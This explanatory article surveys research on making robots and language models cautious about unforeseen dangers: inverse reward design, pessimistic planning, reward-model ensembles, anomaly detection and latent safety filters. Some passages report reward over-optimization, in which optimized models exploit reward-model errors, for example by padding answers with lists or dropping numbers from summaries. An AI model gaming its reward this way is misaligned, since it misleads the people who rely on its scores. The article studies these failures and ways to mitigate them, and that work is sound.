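Suppose an engineer named Alice programs a robot to cross a field quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should instead treat the function as evidence about what Alice wants, but only in the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

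They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment. If w is the reward that the designer truly wants, then

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(k × value, under w, of the training behavior it produces)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and k measures how good the designer is at the job. If k is 0, the designer writes rewards at random. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible true reward:

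P(w | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | w) × P(w)

where P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward.

Suppose the delivery robot's training building has two ten-step routes, one over tile and one over carpet, and no open shaft. The designer can write a reward that sends the robot over tile or one that sends it over carpet, and chooses the tile reward. The robot starts with three equally likely candidates for the true reward, and k is 1.

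| Possible true reward | Value of tile route | Value of carpet route | Penalty for the shaft | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers tile, ignores shafts | 9 | 7 | 0 | 47% |
| Prefers tile, penalizes shafts | 9 | 7 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Prefers carpet, ignores shafts | 7 | 9 | 0 | 6% |

A designer who wants tile writes the tile reward with probability e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁷), or 88 percent, while one who wants carpet writes it only 12 percent of the time. The written reward is therefore good evidence about whether the designer wants carpet, but it leaves the first two hypotheses tied because the training behavior never involved a shaft. Ordinary training would settle on one of them, but inverse reward design keeps both.

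The real calculation is much harder, because the robot has to work out what behavior every alternative reward would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses only a sample of the alternatives. The other treats the training behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it k times, then applies inverse reinforcement learning.

### Planning for the worst case

Keeping both hypotheses doesn't help if the robot averages them. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 20 points and each step subtracts 1. A direct path takes four steps and crosses one unknown cell, while a detour takes eight steps over familiar cells. The unknown cell is worth −30, 0 or +30 points, with equal probability.

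| Value of the unknown cell | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | −14 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| +30 | 46 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |
| Worst case | −14 | 12 |

A planner that maximizes the average takes the direct path. It would do so even if the possible values were −3,000, 0 and +3,000, because the extremes cancel out. A worst-case planner compares −14 with 12 and takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the worst case separately at every step:

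path score = sum over all steps of the lowest score that any sampled hypothesis gives that step

Instead of taking the worst case at each step, the planner could have used the single hypothesis that is worst for the whole path. Suppose a path crosses two unknown cells. Under one hypothesis the first is worth −30 and the second +30, and under the other the values are reversed. The whole path scores 0 under either hypothesis, but a planner that takes the worst case at each step counts −30 for both cells and scores the path −60.

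The more cautious rule, which assumes the worst at each step instead of over the whole path, worked substantially better in the tests, probably because the robot had only a sample of the possible rewards. With this rule, one sampled reward can penalize lava and another can penalize a different hazard, whereas judging the whole path requires a single sampled reward that is right about every kind of terrain.

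### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test map was 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the two simpler versions, the robot's sensors identified each terrain directly. One version had a lava sensor, which the written reward did not use because there was no lava in training. The other had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one set and like the target to the other. The robot that took the reward literally could mistake lava for the target, while the pessimistic robot preferred a target on which both sets agreed.

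The harder versions had no lava sensor. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, and lava produced a different pattern from the other terrains. The designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these three terrains, so its score for lava was arbitrary. The pessimistic robot still avoided lava about as well as in the simpler versions. Many formulas fitted the training behavior, and some gave lava a low score.

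All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target. Every lava cell then received one of those three labels, and a cell mislabeled as a target looked like the best place on the map. The inference also became harder, because the robot had to use a linear formula over the raw numbers to explain behavior based on these labels, and work out how uncertain that formula was. A robot that sorts everything it sees into known categories can lose the evidence that something is new before it applies any pessimism.

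### Pessimism needs a reference point

The worst case depends on where zero lies on each hypothesis's reward scale. Suppose the robot can wait or go and has two hypotheses about the true reward.

| | Wait | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0 | 5 |
| Hypothesis B | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case | 0 | 5 |
| Hypothesis A with 20 points added | 20 | 25 |
| New worst case | 10 | 8 |

Adding 20 points to both actions under hypothesis A doesn't change which one scores higher under that hypothesis, and going still has the higher average. But the worst-case choice switches from going to waiting. Preference data and written rewards don't determine these constants, so the designers have to choose a common reference point.

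One option is to give the robot's starting state a score of zero under every hypothesis. The robot then stays where it is unless another plan scores above zero under every hypothesis. Another option is to measure each plan against the average behavior in training, which worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was because the test maps still allowed paths much like the training ones, and expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

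### The true reward has to be among the hypotheses

Pessimism can't protect the robot from a danger that none of its hypotheses penalize. Suppose the delivery robot considers only linear formulas based on its bumpiness reading, which is lower at the open shaft than on any floor. Any such formula that scores tile above carpet scores the shaft higher still, so even in the worst case the robot rates the shaft as the best place in the building. Adding a depth sensor gives the formulas a weight on depth that the training behavior doesn't determine, and a pessimistic robot will then assume that depth is bad.

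Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example. If Lavaland described terrain only by red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward could represent what the designer wanted. They also assumed that designers make independent random errors. A designer who keeps forgetting the same kind of hazard would violate that assumption.

### Asking instead of avoiding

The detour in the earlier example also avoids the cell when it is worth +30. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this the giant pot of gold problem and expected the solution to involve asking the designer questions.

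In the example, the robot does much better on average if it can ask for the cell's value before setting out, even if asking takes 1 point off its score. It then takes the detour if the value is −30 and the direct path otherwise, for an average of (12 + 16 + 46) / 3 − 1, or about 23.7 points. Without asking, it averages 16 points on the direct path and 12 on the detour. Its worst outcome when it asks is 11 points, only 1 less than always taking the detour.

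*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined worst-case planning with questions to the designer. An earlier method, Active Inverse Reward Design, showed a designer several candidate rewards and asked which produced the best behavior in one training environment. Liampas's robot collected the environments it encountered into batches. For each batch, the program chose the question with the highest expected information and asked it separately for every environment. It then used the answers to update the probabilities of the possible rewards before the next batch.

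In a 12-by-12 grid world, the earlier method came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. With ten environments per batch, the new method identified it after one question, answered ten times. When each batch introduced features that the robot had never seen, the new method needed about 40 answers. Spreading the questions across environments was more efficient because different environments reveal different parts of a reward.

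A program that knew the true reward supplied all the answers, and a person would find the comparisons harder. The robot also collects an environment for the next batch by working in it, so it has to rely on pessimism to stay safe until someone answers. The pessimistic robot chose less uncertain paths than a planner that used the average reward, but it sometimes stayed near its starting point and ignored the goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". The best version tested subtracted a moderate penalty for uncertainty from the average reward instead of using the worst case.

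### Pessimism about how the world works

A robot can know exactly what its designer wants and still be wrong about the consequences of its actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that is pessimistic about the entire environment. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow from any history of actions. It gives each model a probability, which it updates as it learns.

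At each step, the agent ranks the world models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total exceeds a threshold, β. Suppose five world models have probabilities of 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 percent. If β is 0.9, the agent keeps the first three, which total 95 percent. If β is 0.995, it keeps all five. It then chooses the policy with the best result in the worst world model it has kept:

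chosen policy = the one that maximizes the lowest expected reward over the kept world models

If open elevator doors are deadly only in the fifth world model, the agent is cautious about them at the higher threshold and ignores the danger at the lower one.

An agent this cautious would seldom try anything new, so it also has a mentor. Before each action, it samples one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the agent lets the mentor act. It also defers to the mentor whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

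Suppose the agent's worst-case value is 0.4 and the mentor's estimated value is 0.7. The agent defers if the random amount is 0.1 but not if it is 0.5. The agent is therefore more likely to defer when the potential gain from the mentor is large.

### What the theorem promises

Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause a given event for the first time. Let E be any event that a program could detect from the agent's history and next action within certain limits on time and memory. Then

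P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the initial probability of the world model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and gives zero reward forever after that.

The agent can't rule out this pessimistic world model before E happens, because until then it makes the same predictions as the true model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps it, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will therefore choose another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, defer to the mentor. The proof requires real rewards to always be at least slightly above zero.

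The theorem is a rare formal result that covers an unforeseen danger, because it applies without anyone having to describe E or know that it is bad. For example, if the robot's sensors can distinguish the new floor sealant from the old one, driving over the new one is an unprecedented event, and the theorem applies even though nobody suspects a toxic vapor.

The guarantee holds only if the agent's list includes both the true world and its gloomy counterpart. The mentor is still allowed to cause E, so an unsuspecting mentor could send the robot over the sealant. The required pessimism can also be extreme. If w is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. If w is smaller than 1 − β, the formula gives no guarantee. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, because it raises the probability of both the true world and its counterpart.

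The agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring approaches zero. In one example, the agent outperforms a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and an action worth half a point, because it learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But these results describe only the long run, with no deadline for reaching it. Plaut and colleagues' mentor guarantees set finite limits and don't require a prior over possible worlds, but they assume that similar situations call for similar actions.

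Cohen and Hutter's agent also requires far too much computation to run, except with very simple world models. They present it as a target for practical approximations.

### Several reward models instead of one

Developers of language models use a cheaper form of pessimism, an ensemble of reward models that learn from the same human preferences. Suppose five models score the open shaft at 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, and all five score a door sill at 0.4. The shaft's average is 0.6, so a robot that uses the average goes down the shaft. If it uses the lowest score, it crosses the sill. A third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

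score = average − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 0.64 here. If λ is 0.5, the shaft scores 0.28, and the robot again chooses the sill.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the three rules in a setup designed by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A large reward model stands in for human judgment and labels the training data for smaller ones. Researchers then optimize a language model against the small models and check the results with the large one. With a single small model, the large model's score typically rises and then falls while the small model's score keeps rising, a pattern called over-optimization.

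Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final score by up to about 30 percent over a single model, and by up to about 75 percent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the lowest of the five scores, or penalizing variance among them, prevented over-optimization in these tests, but averaging the scores did not when labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

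These results were encouraging, but a learned model defined what counted as a good answer. *Helping or Herding?* used human preferences and reached a more negative conclusion. Ensembles reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it, and taking the lowest score generally did worse than the other rules for combining scores. The lowest score is meaningful only if the models share a reference point, so the researchers trained each model to keep the sum of its two scores for every compared pair close to zero.

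### Why models trained alike share mistakes

An ensemble detects a mistake only if some of its members avoid it. If five reward models all learn from ordinary floors that smooth is good, all five will give the open shaft the highest score. Their agreement is weak evidence that the shaft is safe, because their training data all have the same gap.

*Helping or Herding?* compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In the first, all members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In the second, each member was pretrained separately. On a summarization task, a larger reward model scored the optimized summaries higher than the originals 85.3 percent of the time when they were optimized with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with the first kind of ensemble and 90 percent with the second.

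Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some mistakes. An assistant trained against one of these ensembles came to write about half its answers as lists, compared with 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length. Reward models for factual accuracy encouraged very short summaries that left out numbers, since a summary with little content contains few errors. The researchers explain that the models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all be confidently wrong about cases far from their training data. Most catastrophes would be far from that data.

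Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared mistakes limit an ensemble. If J models make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the ensemble's error = σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60 percent of a single model's, and 100 reduce it only to 50.5 percent. In one test, four real models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

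They also proved that disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every member makes. Suppose all five models give an answer 8 points. Its true quality could be 8, or 3 with every model scoring it 5 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as a verified solution, can distinguish them. A stronger model is an imperfect substitute for that evidence, because when it is wrong, the whole ensemble would appear to share a mistake.

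### What newer methods add

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three scoring rules are versions of one formula:

score = −τ × ln(average of e^(−r/τ))

where r is each model's score and τ sets the degree of caution. One can picture an adversary who shifts weight toward the lowest scores and pays a price for doing so. If τ is very large, the price is too high and the formula gives the average. As τ approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. The variance penalty is an approximation, with λ equal to 1/(2τ), that is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. For the five scores of the shaft, the results are as follows.

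| τ | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

The door sill scores 0.4, so the robot avoids the shaft in the last two rows but not in the first. In the last row, the variance penalty gives a score lower than any of the five models did, and nothing in the ensemble justifies this. The formula also helps explain why using the lowest score can work worse than using the average, since it ignores the other models' scores. This work is purely theoretical, and estimates from small ensembles are rough. With five models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71 percent.

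How an ensemble's scores are combined may matter less than using an ensemble at all. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions. Ranking answers by their average score led to a correct choice on 12 questions, compared with 13 when ranking by their lowest score and 9 when using the best single model. None of the more elaborate rules was reliably better than averaging. The program that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

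Ensembles also take more compute to train or run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, in which the members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers. Ensemble members that share only their pretraining already make some of the same mistakes, so these members probably share even more.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unusual answers without using an ensemble. They train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its errors are larger on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then used the method to choose among 512 answers per question on three tests.

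| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% correct | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

Without the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 percent, then fell as the number of answers to choose from grew and the search found more wrong answers that the reward model scored highly. The penalty prevented most of that decline. On the two other tests, ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty can catch a mistake that a whole ensemble shares, if the answer is also unusual. But the mistakes in these tests were wrong answers to reasoning questions, and the penalty could miss an unsafe answer that looks typical.

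### What caution costs

For language models, pessimism has often made the results more useful. As with Redwood's injury filter, a rejected answer is easy to replace. But Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method that kept the whole set of chosen answers close to the language model's usual output. They found that it penalized all unusual answers alike, including better ones.

In the earlier grid example, the detour loses 4 points, and a worst-case planner takes it whenever the unknown cell could lose more than that, no matter how unlikely the loss is. Suppose the robot encounters 1,000 such cells, of which one is harmful and the rest are worth 0 points. Detouring around all of them loses 4,000 points, which is worthwhile only if the harm would lose more than that. A fall down an elevator shaft probably would and a scratched wheel wouldn't, but the worst-case planner would take the detours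 in both cases.

If every route contains something unfamiliar, the robot may not move at all. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent drops the least likely world models for this reason, but a low threshold can also discard the only model that contains the danger.

The mentor keeps pessimism from holding the robot back too much by going first. A pessimistic robot that has never passed a Christmas tree might wait in the lobby until an employee drives it past one. If nothing bad happens, the robot can discard the world model in which passing a tree ends all reward, and it can pass the next tree alone. One demonstration is little work for a tree that stays up for a month, but the staff may be less patient if the robot needs another for every new poster, plant and pair of shoes in the corridor.

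## Can unfamiliarity be used as a sign of danger?

Unfamiliarity is a useful warning sign, but many unfamiliar things are harmless and some dangers look ordinary. A pessimistic robot needs a hypothesis that predicts disaster, but an anomaly detector only measures how much a situation differs from the training data. It needs no list of hazards, so it could react to a danger that nobody has foreseen. Plaut and colleagues' theorems depend on such a detector.

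### Three measures of novelty

A density detector fits a probability distribution to familiar data and flags inputs that are unlikely under it. If the distribution is a bell curve, the score is the number of standard deviations from the average. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many features. Suppose the delivery robot meets tile, carpet and door sills equally often, so that its bumpiness readings average 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.41. The open elevator shaft, with a reading of 0, is 1.6 standard deviations from the average, only slightly farther than the door sill, which is 1.3 away. If the robot also has a depth sensor whose readings on solid floors vary by about a centimeter, a 12-meter shaft is 1,200 standard deviations from the average depth reading.

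An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list. If it is trained on images of ordinary corridors, it reconstructs corridors well and most other scenes badly, so the difference between the original and the copy, called the reconstruction error, can serve as a novelty score.

Engineers can also use disagreement within an ensemble to detect unfamiliar inputs, as they do with reward models. Networks trained on the same data tend to give similar outputs for inputs close to that data and different outputs elsewhere.

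Each score needs a threshold. Engineers often set it so that 95 percent of familiar inputs score below it. The detector then flags one familiar input in 20, even if all of them are safe.

### Dangers made of familiar parts

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a test in which a robot closed boxes of familiar sizes in 91 percent of attempts and boxes of unfamiliar sizes in 41 percent. At those rates, in 100 attempts of each kind, a detector that flagged every unfamiliar box would catch the 59 failures with unfamiliar boxes and miss the nine with familiar ones. Of its 100 alarms, 41 would be false.

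Some dangers are odd combinations of familiar things. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls these semantic anomalies. Its examples include a Tesla whose driving system disengaged because of a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, and others that braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The cars correctly detected the traffic lights and stop signs, which are both common in driving data.

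In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. In 250 scenes the object looked nothing like the blocks or bowls, and in another 250 it was a lookalike, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks. The lookalikes hurt the arm's performance most. An autoencoder flagged 24 percent of the unrelated objects and 51 percent of the lookalikes. It missed the other lookalikes because a table with a purple spatula on it looks much like a table with purple blocks. The arm also failed in about 30 percent of scenes with no extra object.

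### Imagining a way out of a crash

An alarm alone doesn't tell a robot what to do, and it may come when no safe action is left. A latent safety filter therefore looks ahead. Its world model compresses each camera image into a latent, a short list of numbers, and predicts the next latent for any action. A classifier trained on labeled recordings gives each latent a safety margin, which is positive for a safe state and negative for a failure. The filter then learns a value for every state:

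V(state) = min{ margin(state), highest V(next state) over all actions }

A state's value is the lowest margin on the safest available path, so a negative value means the robot will fail whatever it does. If the filter added up the margins instead, good steps after a crash could offset the crash. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state, and if that state's value is too low, it substitutes the safest action it knows.

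A safety filter that learns from a world model's predictions can be no better than those predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden rectangle. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into the rectangle, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that learns from such predictions will treat the rectangle as harmless.

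The same could happen to the delivery robot at the elevator shaft. The table gives the robot's safety margin over four steps toward the open doors.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | 4 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Outcome in the world model | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| World model, with the jump counted as a failure | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the robot lands on a familiar floor at step 4, so the plan looks safe. The third row shows the remedy that Seo and colleagues proposed in their method, UNISafe.

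### Turning disagreement into a failure

UNISafe adds four steps to an ordinary latent safety filter.

1. The researchers train an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and an action.
2. They calculate how much the networks disagree about each transition.
3. They use recordings held back from training to choose a threshold, ε, for the disagreement.
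4. They count every transition above the threshold as a failure, along with the failures that the classifier recognizes, and train the filter to avoid both.

The disagreement score has to separate missing knowledge from randomness in the world. It is

score = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. For a choice among a few outcomes, H is −ln of the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose two networks predict whether a falling block will land on the left or the right. If both give each side a 50 percent chance, the average prediction is also 50–50. Both terms equal 0.69 and the score is 0, because the networks agree that the outcome is random. If one network is certain of left and the other of right, the average is still 50–50, but each separate prediction has an H of 0. The score is then 0.69, and more data could settle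 the question.

The score measures the unfamiliarity of a transition rather than of a single state, because the imagined state after a jump looks normal by itself. In a test with a simulated car, a density detector that used only the latent representation missed 44 percent of the unsafe states, while a version that also used the action missed 12 percent.

The new safety margin combines the two kinds of failure:

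new margin = min{ old margin, κ × (ε − score) }

where κ is a positive number that scales the second term. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the score exceeds ε. Because the filter looks ahead, it also avoids states from which every path leads to one of these failures, so a car can turn away before it reaches the unfamiliar area. If even the safest action scores above the threshold, the robot should halt and call a person.

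### What the calibration guarantees

The threshold here also comes from conformal prediction, which *AnySafe* used to compare pictures of a forbidden outcome. For the car, Seo and colleagues held back 500 recordings. For each recording, they found the score that 95 percent of its steps stayed below, and they set the threshold at the 476th smallest of these 500 scores. If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 95 percent chance that at least 95 percent of its steps will score below the threshold.

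The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not ensure that the detector will catch any danger. If someone replaced the disagreement score with random numbers and calibrated the threshold the same way, the guarantee would still hold, but the detector would flag only about 5 percent of dangerous steps. A guarantee about missed dangers would require examples of those dangers, which nobody has for unknown ones. The limit on false alarms is also loose, since a familiar run of 1,000 steps could contain 50 false alarms and still meet it.

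### A car, some blocks and a tower

The first car test closely resembles the problem of a catastrophe missing from the training data. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 safe trajectories, none of which entered the failure zones, which were strips along two edges of the map. UNISafe correctly classified 95 percent of the unsafe states and 93 percent of the safe ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 0.94. The published table counts safe states as positives, so its true positive rate is the 93 percent figure. When the filter controlled the car from random starting points, 97 percent of the runs stayed safe.

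The filter's performance depended heavily on how its threshold was calibrated. Raising the threshold by 0.3 made the filter miss 56 percent of the unsafe states, and lowering it by 0.3 increased false alarms from 7 to 15 percent.

This is good evidence that disagreement can replace missing examples of failure, but the test was favorable because the area the car had never visited was also the dangerous one. In a second test, the car had to avoid a circle in the middle of the map but could safely leave the map. The area outside was also unfamiliar, so the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there and keep the filter from being overly cautious. A robot in a new building would not have this information about which unfamiliar places were harmless.

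In the second test, both filters also improved quickly when given real examples of failure. With 1,000 expert trajectories and no failures, UNISafe's balanced accuracy was 0.84, while a filter that relied only on labeled failures scored 0.50, no better than guessing. Adding 50 random trajectories, some of which hit the obstacle, raised UNISafe's score to 0.93 and the other filter's to 0.84. With 500 random trajectories, both reached 0.97.

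In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. A learned policy chose the actions, and each filter could override them. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Method | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 1% |
| CQL, a conservative offline method | 33% | 4% |
| COMBO, a conservative offline method with a world model | 41% | 12% |
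| Filter for known failures only | 30% | 1% |
| Filter trained on safe data only | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a score that mixes in randomness | 18% | 28% |

The two offline methods lower the estimated value of actions missing from the data, but they don't measure uncertainty or mark new states as failures. The version of UNISafe in the last row had the fewest failures, largely because it often prevented the arm from finishing. It completed the task safely in 54 percent of runs, compared with 72 percent for standard UNISafe.

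UNISafe's training data for this task included failures, so the filter trained on safe data better shows how much detecting novelty alone can help. That filter prevented about a third of the failures. When the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, it prevented only about an eighth, lowering the share of runs that failed from 52 percent to 46 percent, while UNISafe lowered it to 22 percent.

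UNISafe did best on a real robot arm playing Jenga, the game of removing blocks from a tower without knocking it over. The researchers trained the world model on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. With UNISafe, the tower fell in 8 percent of the replays, compared with 82 percent for the filter that relied only on labeled failures. UNISafe overrode 19 percent of the actions. The arrangement of blocks stayed nearly the same throughout, and the researchers say the model can't reliably protect a very different tower, although it can detect that the tower is unfamiliar. UNISafe kept working when a block changed color and halted when the scene looked radically different.

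### Confident and wrong

A prediction can be wrong even when disagreement is low. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined the type of world model that UNISafe uses, on four simulated walking and balancing tasks. They started 50-step simulations from unfamiliar states and compared the predictions with what the same actions would really have done. The ensemble disagreed at first, but its disagreement soon fell to the level for familiar states while the prediction errors kept growing. The simulations had drifted back to familiar behavior that no longer matched reality, and they systematically overestimated the reward. UNISafe can still catch such an error if it flags the first few transitions, but if it misses them, the rest of the simulation will look normal.

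In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found a case where the ensemble's disagreement never rose. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. On the patch, the car traveled farther at each step than the model predicted. But the ensemble's members had all learned from the same recordings, so they all made the same mistake. Their disagreement was no higher on the patch than elsewhere and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

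Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly. At each step, it works as follows.

1. The filter compares the latent that the world model predicted with the latent computed from the new camera image. The distance between them is the prediction error.
2. It uses the errors so far to choose a radius around the next prediction.
3. It searches within this radius for the latent with the lowest safety value.
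4. If that value is too low, it replaces the proposed action with a safer one.

The third step applies pessimism to the robot's predicted state instead of its reward function. When the model predicts well, the radius of uncertainty around that state is small and the filter rarely interferes. On the slippery patch, prediction errors rose sharply, so the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

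The filter sets the radius using a rule called adaptive conformal inference. In the experiments with robot arms, the target was for errors to exceed the radius in 20 percent of steps, so the filter began with the 80th percentile of past errors. Each error outside the radius raised the percentile by 4 points, and each error inside lowered it by 1. These changes balance when one error in five falls outside. A fixed maximum radius, calibrated on earlier recordings, keeps the search from reaching latents that correspond to no real situation. The filter uses this maximum at the start, when it has few past errors to calculate from.

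In a simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With ordinary prediction errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures of the methods tested and about the same success rate as the others. Cao and Bansal then made the world model worse by changing its time step or feeding it old images. Their filter then had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished, because it kept classifying the arm's state as unfamiliar and handing control to the backup policy, which eventually brought the arm to a standstill.

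The hardware test used 480 runs in which a real arm threw a tomato from a dustpan toward a trash can. The researchers replayed recorded throws, including some that had missed. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the misses. When the world model received images ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), the new filter prevented twice as many misses as the best alternative.

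### Does the error come in time?

Cao and Bansal's filter can detect a prediction error only after the prediction has failed, so it needs time between the first error and the moment when it can no longer prevent an accident. The car had this time because it reached the slippery patch before the obstacle. In the vase example, the filter with pessimistic search predicted that the vase could topple and pulled the arm back, while a filter without it reacted only after the vase had tilted too far.

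The delivery robot may have less warning. If it travels at one meter per second and a wet floor makes its wheels start slipping a meter before the shaft, the filter, which runs 15 checks a second, has about 15 checks in which to react. But if the floor is dry and every prediction is correct up to the edge, the first error occurs when the front wheels drop. There is no warning with the porcelain cup either, because the error appears only once the cup is falling. UNISafe could do better in both cases if its ensemble disagreed about the next step, since it can reject an action it has never tried.

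Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. They prove a weak limit on how often errors exceed the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, there is a 95 percent probability that errors exceed the radius in at most 30 percent of steps over a long run. In a run of 100 steps, the limit is 47 percent, and the accident could happen in any step where the error exceeds the radius. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, but the filter's own interventions can make them different.

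The method might still help with an unforeseen danger. If the reaction between the floor sealant and the robot's wheels also changed the wheels' grip, the robot would move differently than predicted and become more cautious, even though nobody knew about the vapor. But if the grip stayed the same, a filter relying on cameras and motion sensors would detect nothing.

### How many safe actions a filter refuses

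In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied how cautious a safety filter has to be because it works from a latent. A latent leaves out some of what the camera shows, so two different scenes can produce the same one. The filter then has to treat both scenes alike, even if an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other.

To measure this, Mootz and colleagues sorted recorded actions into groups with similar latents and similar movements. If 45 out of 100 safe actions share a group with at least one dangerous action, a filter that makes one decision per group can block all the dangerous actions only by refusing those 45 as well. They call this fraction the overlap and prove that no such filter can block every dangerous action while refusing a smaller fraction of the safe ones.

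One experiment tested three filter designs on a simulated ball that had to roll through a maze to a goal. One block changed position between episodes and was visible only in the camera images. Each filter was calibrated on 598 labeled hazards to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions. Unlike UNISafe's calibration, this limits missed dangers, but only if future hazards resemble the labeled ones.

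| Source of the filter's latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted, block hazards only | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 48 percent of all episodes ended in a collision. The separate network cut collisions to about 7 percent. The experiment covers only one maze and one world model, with 150 episodes for each filter.

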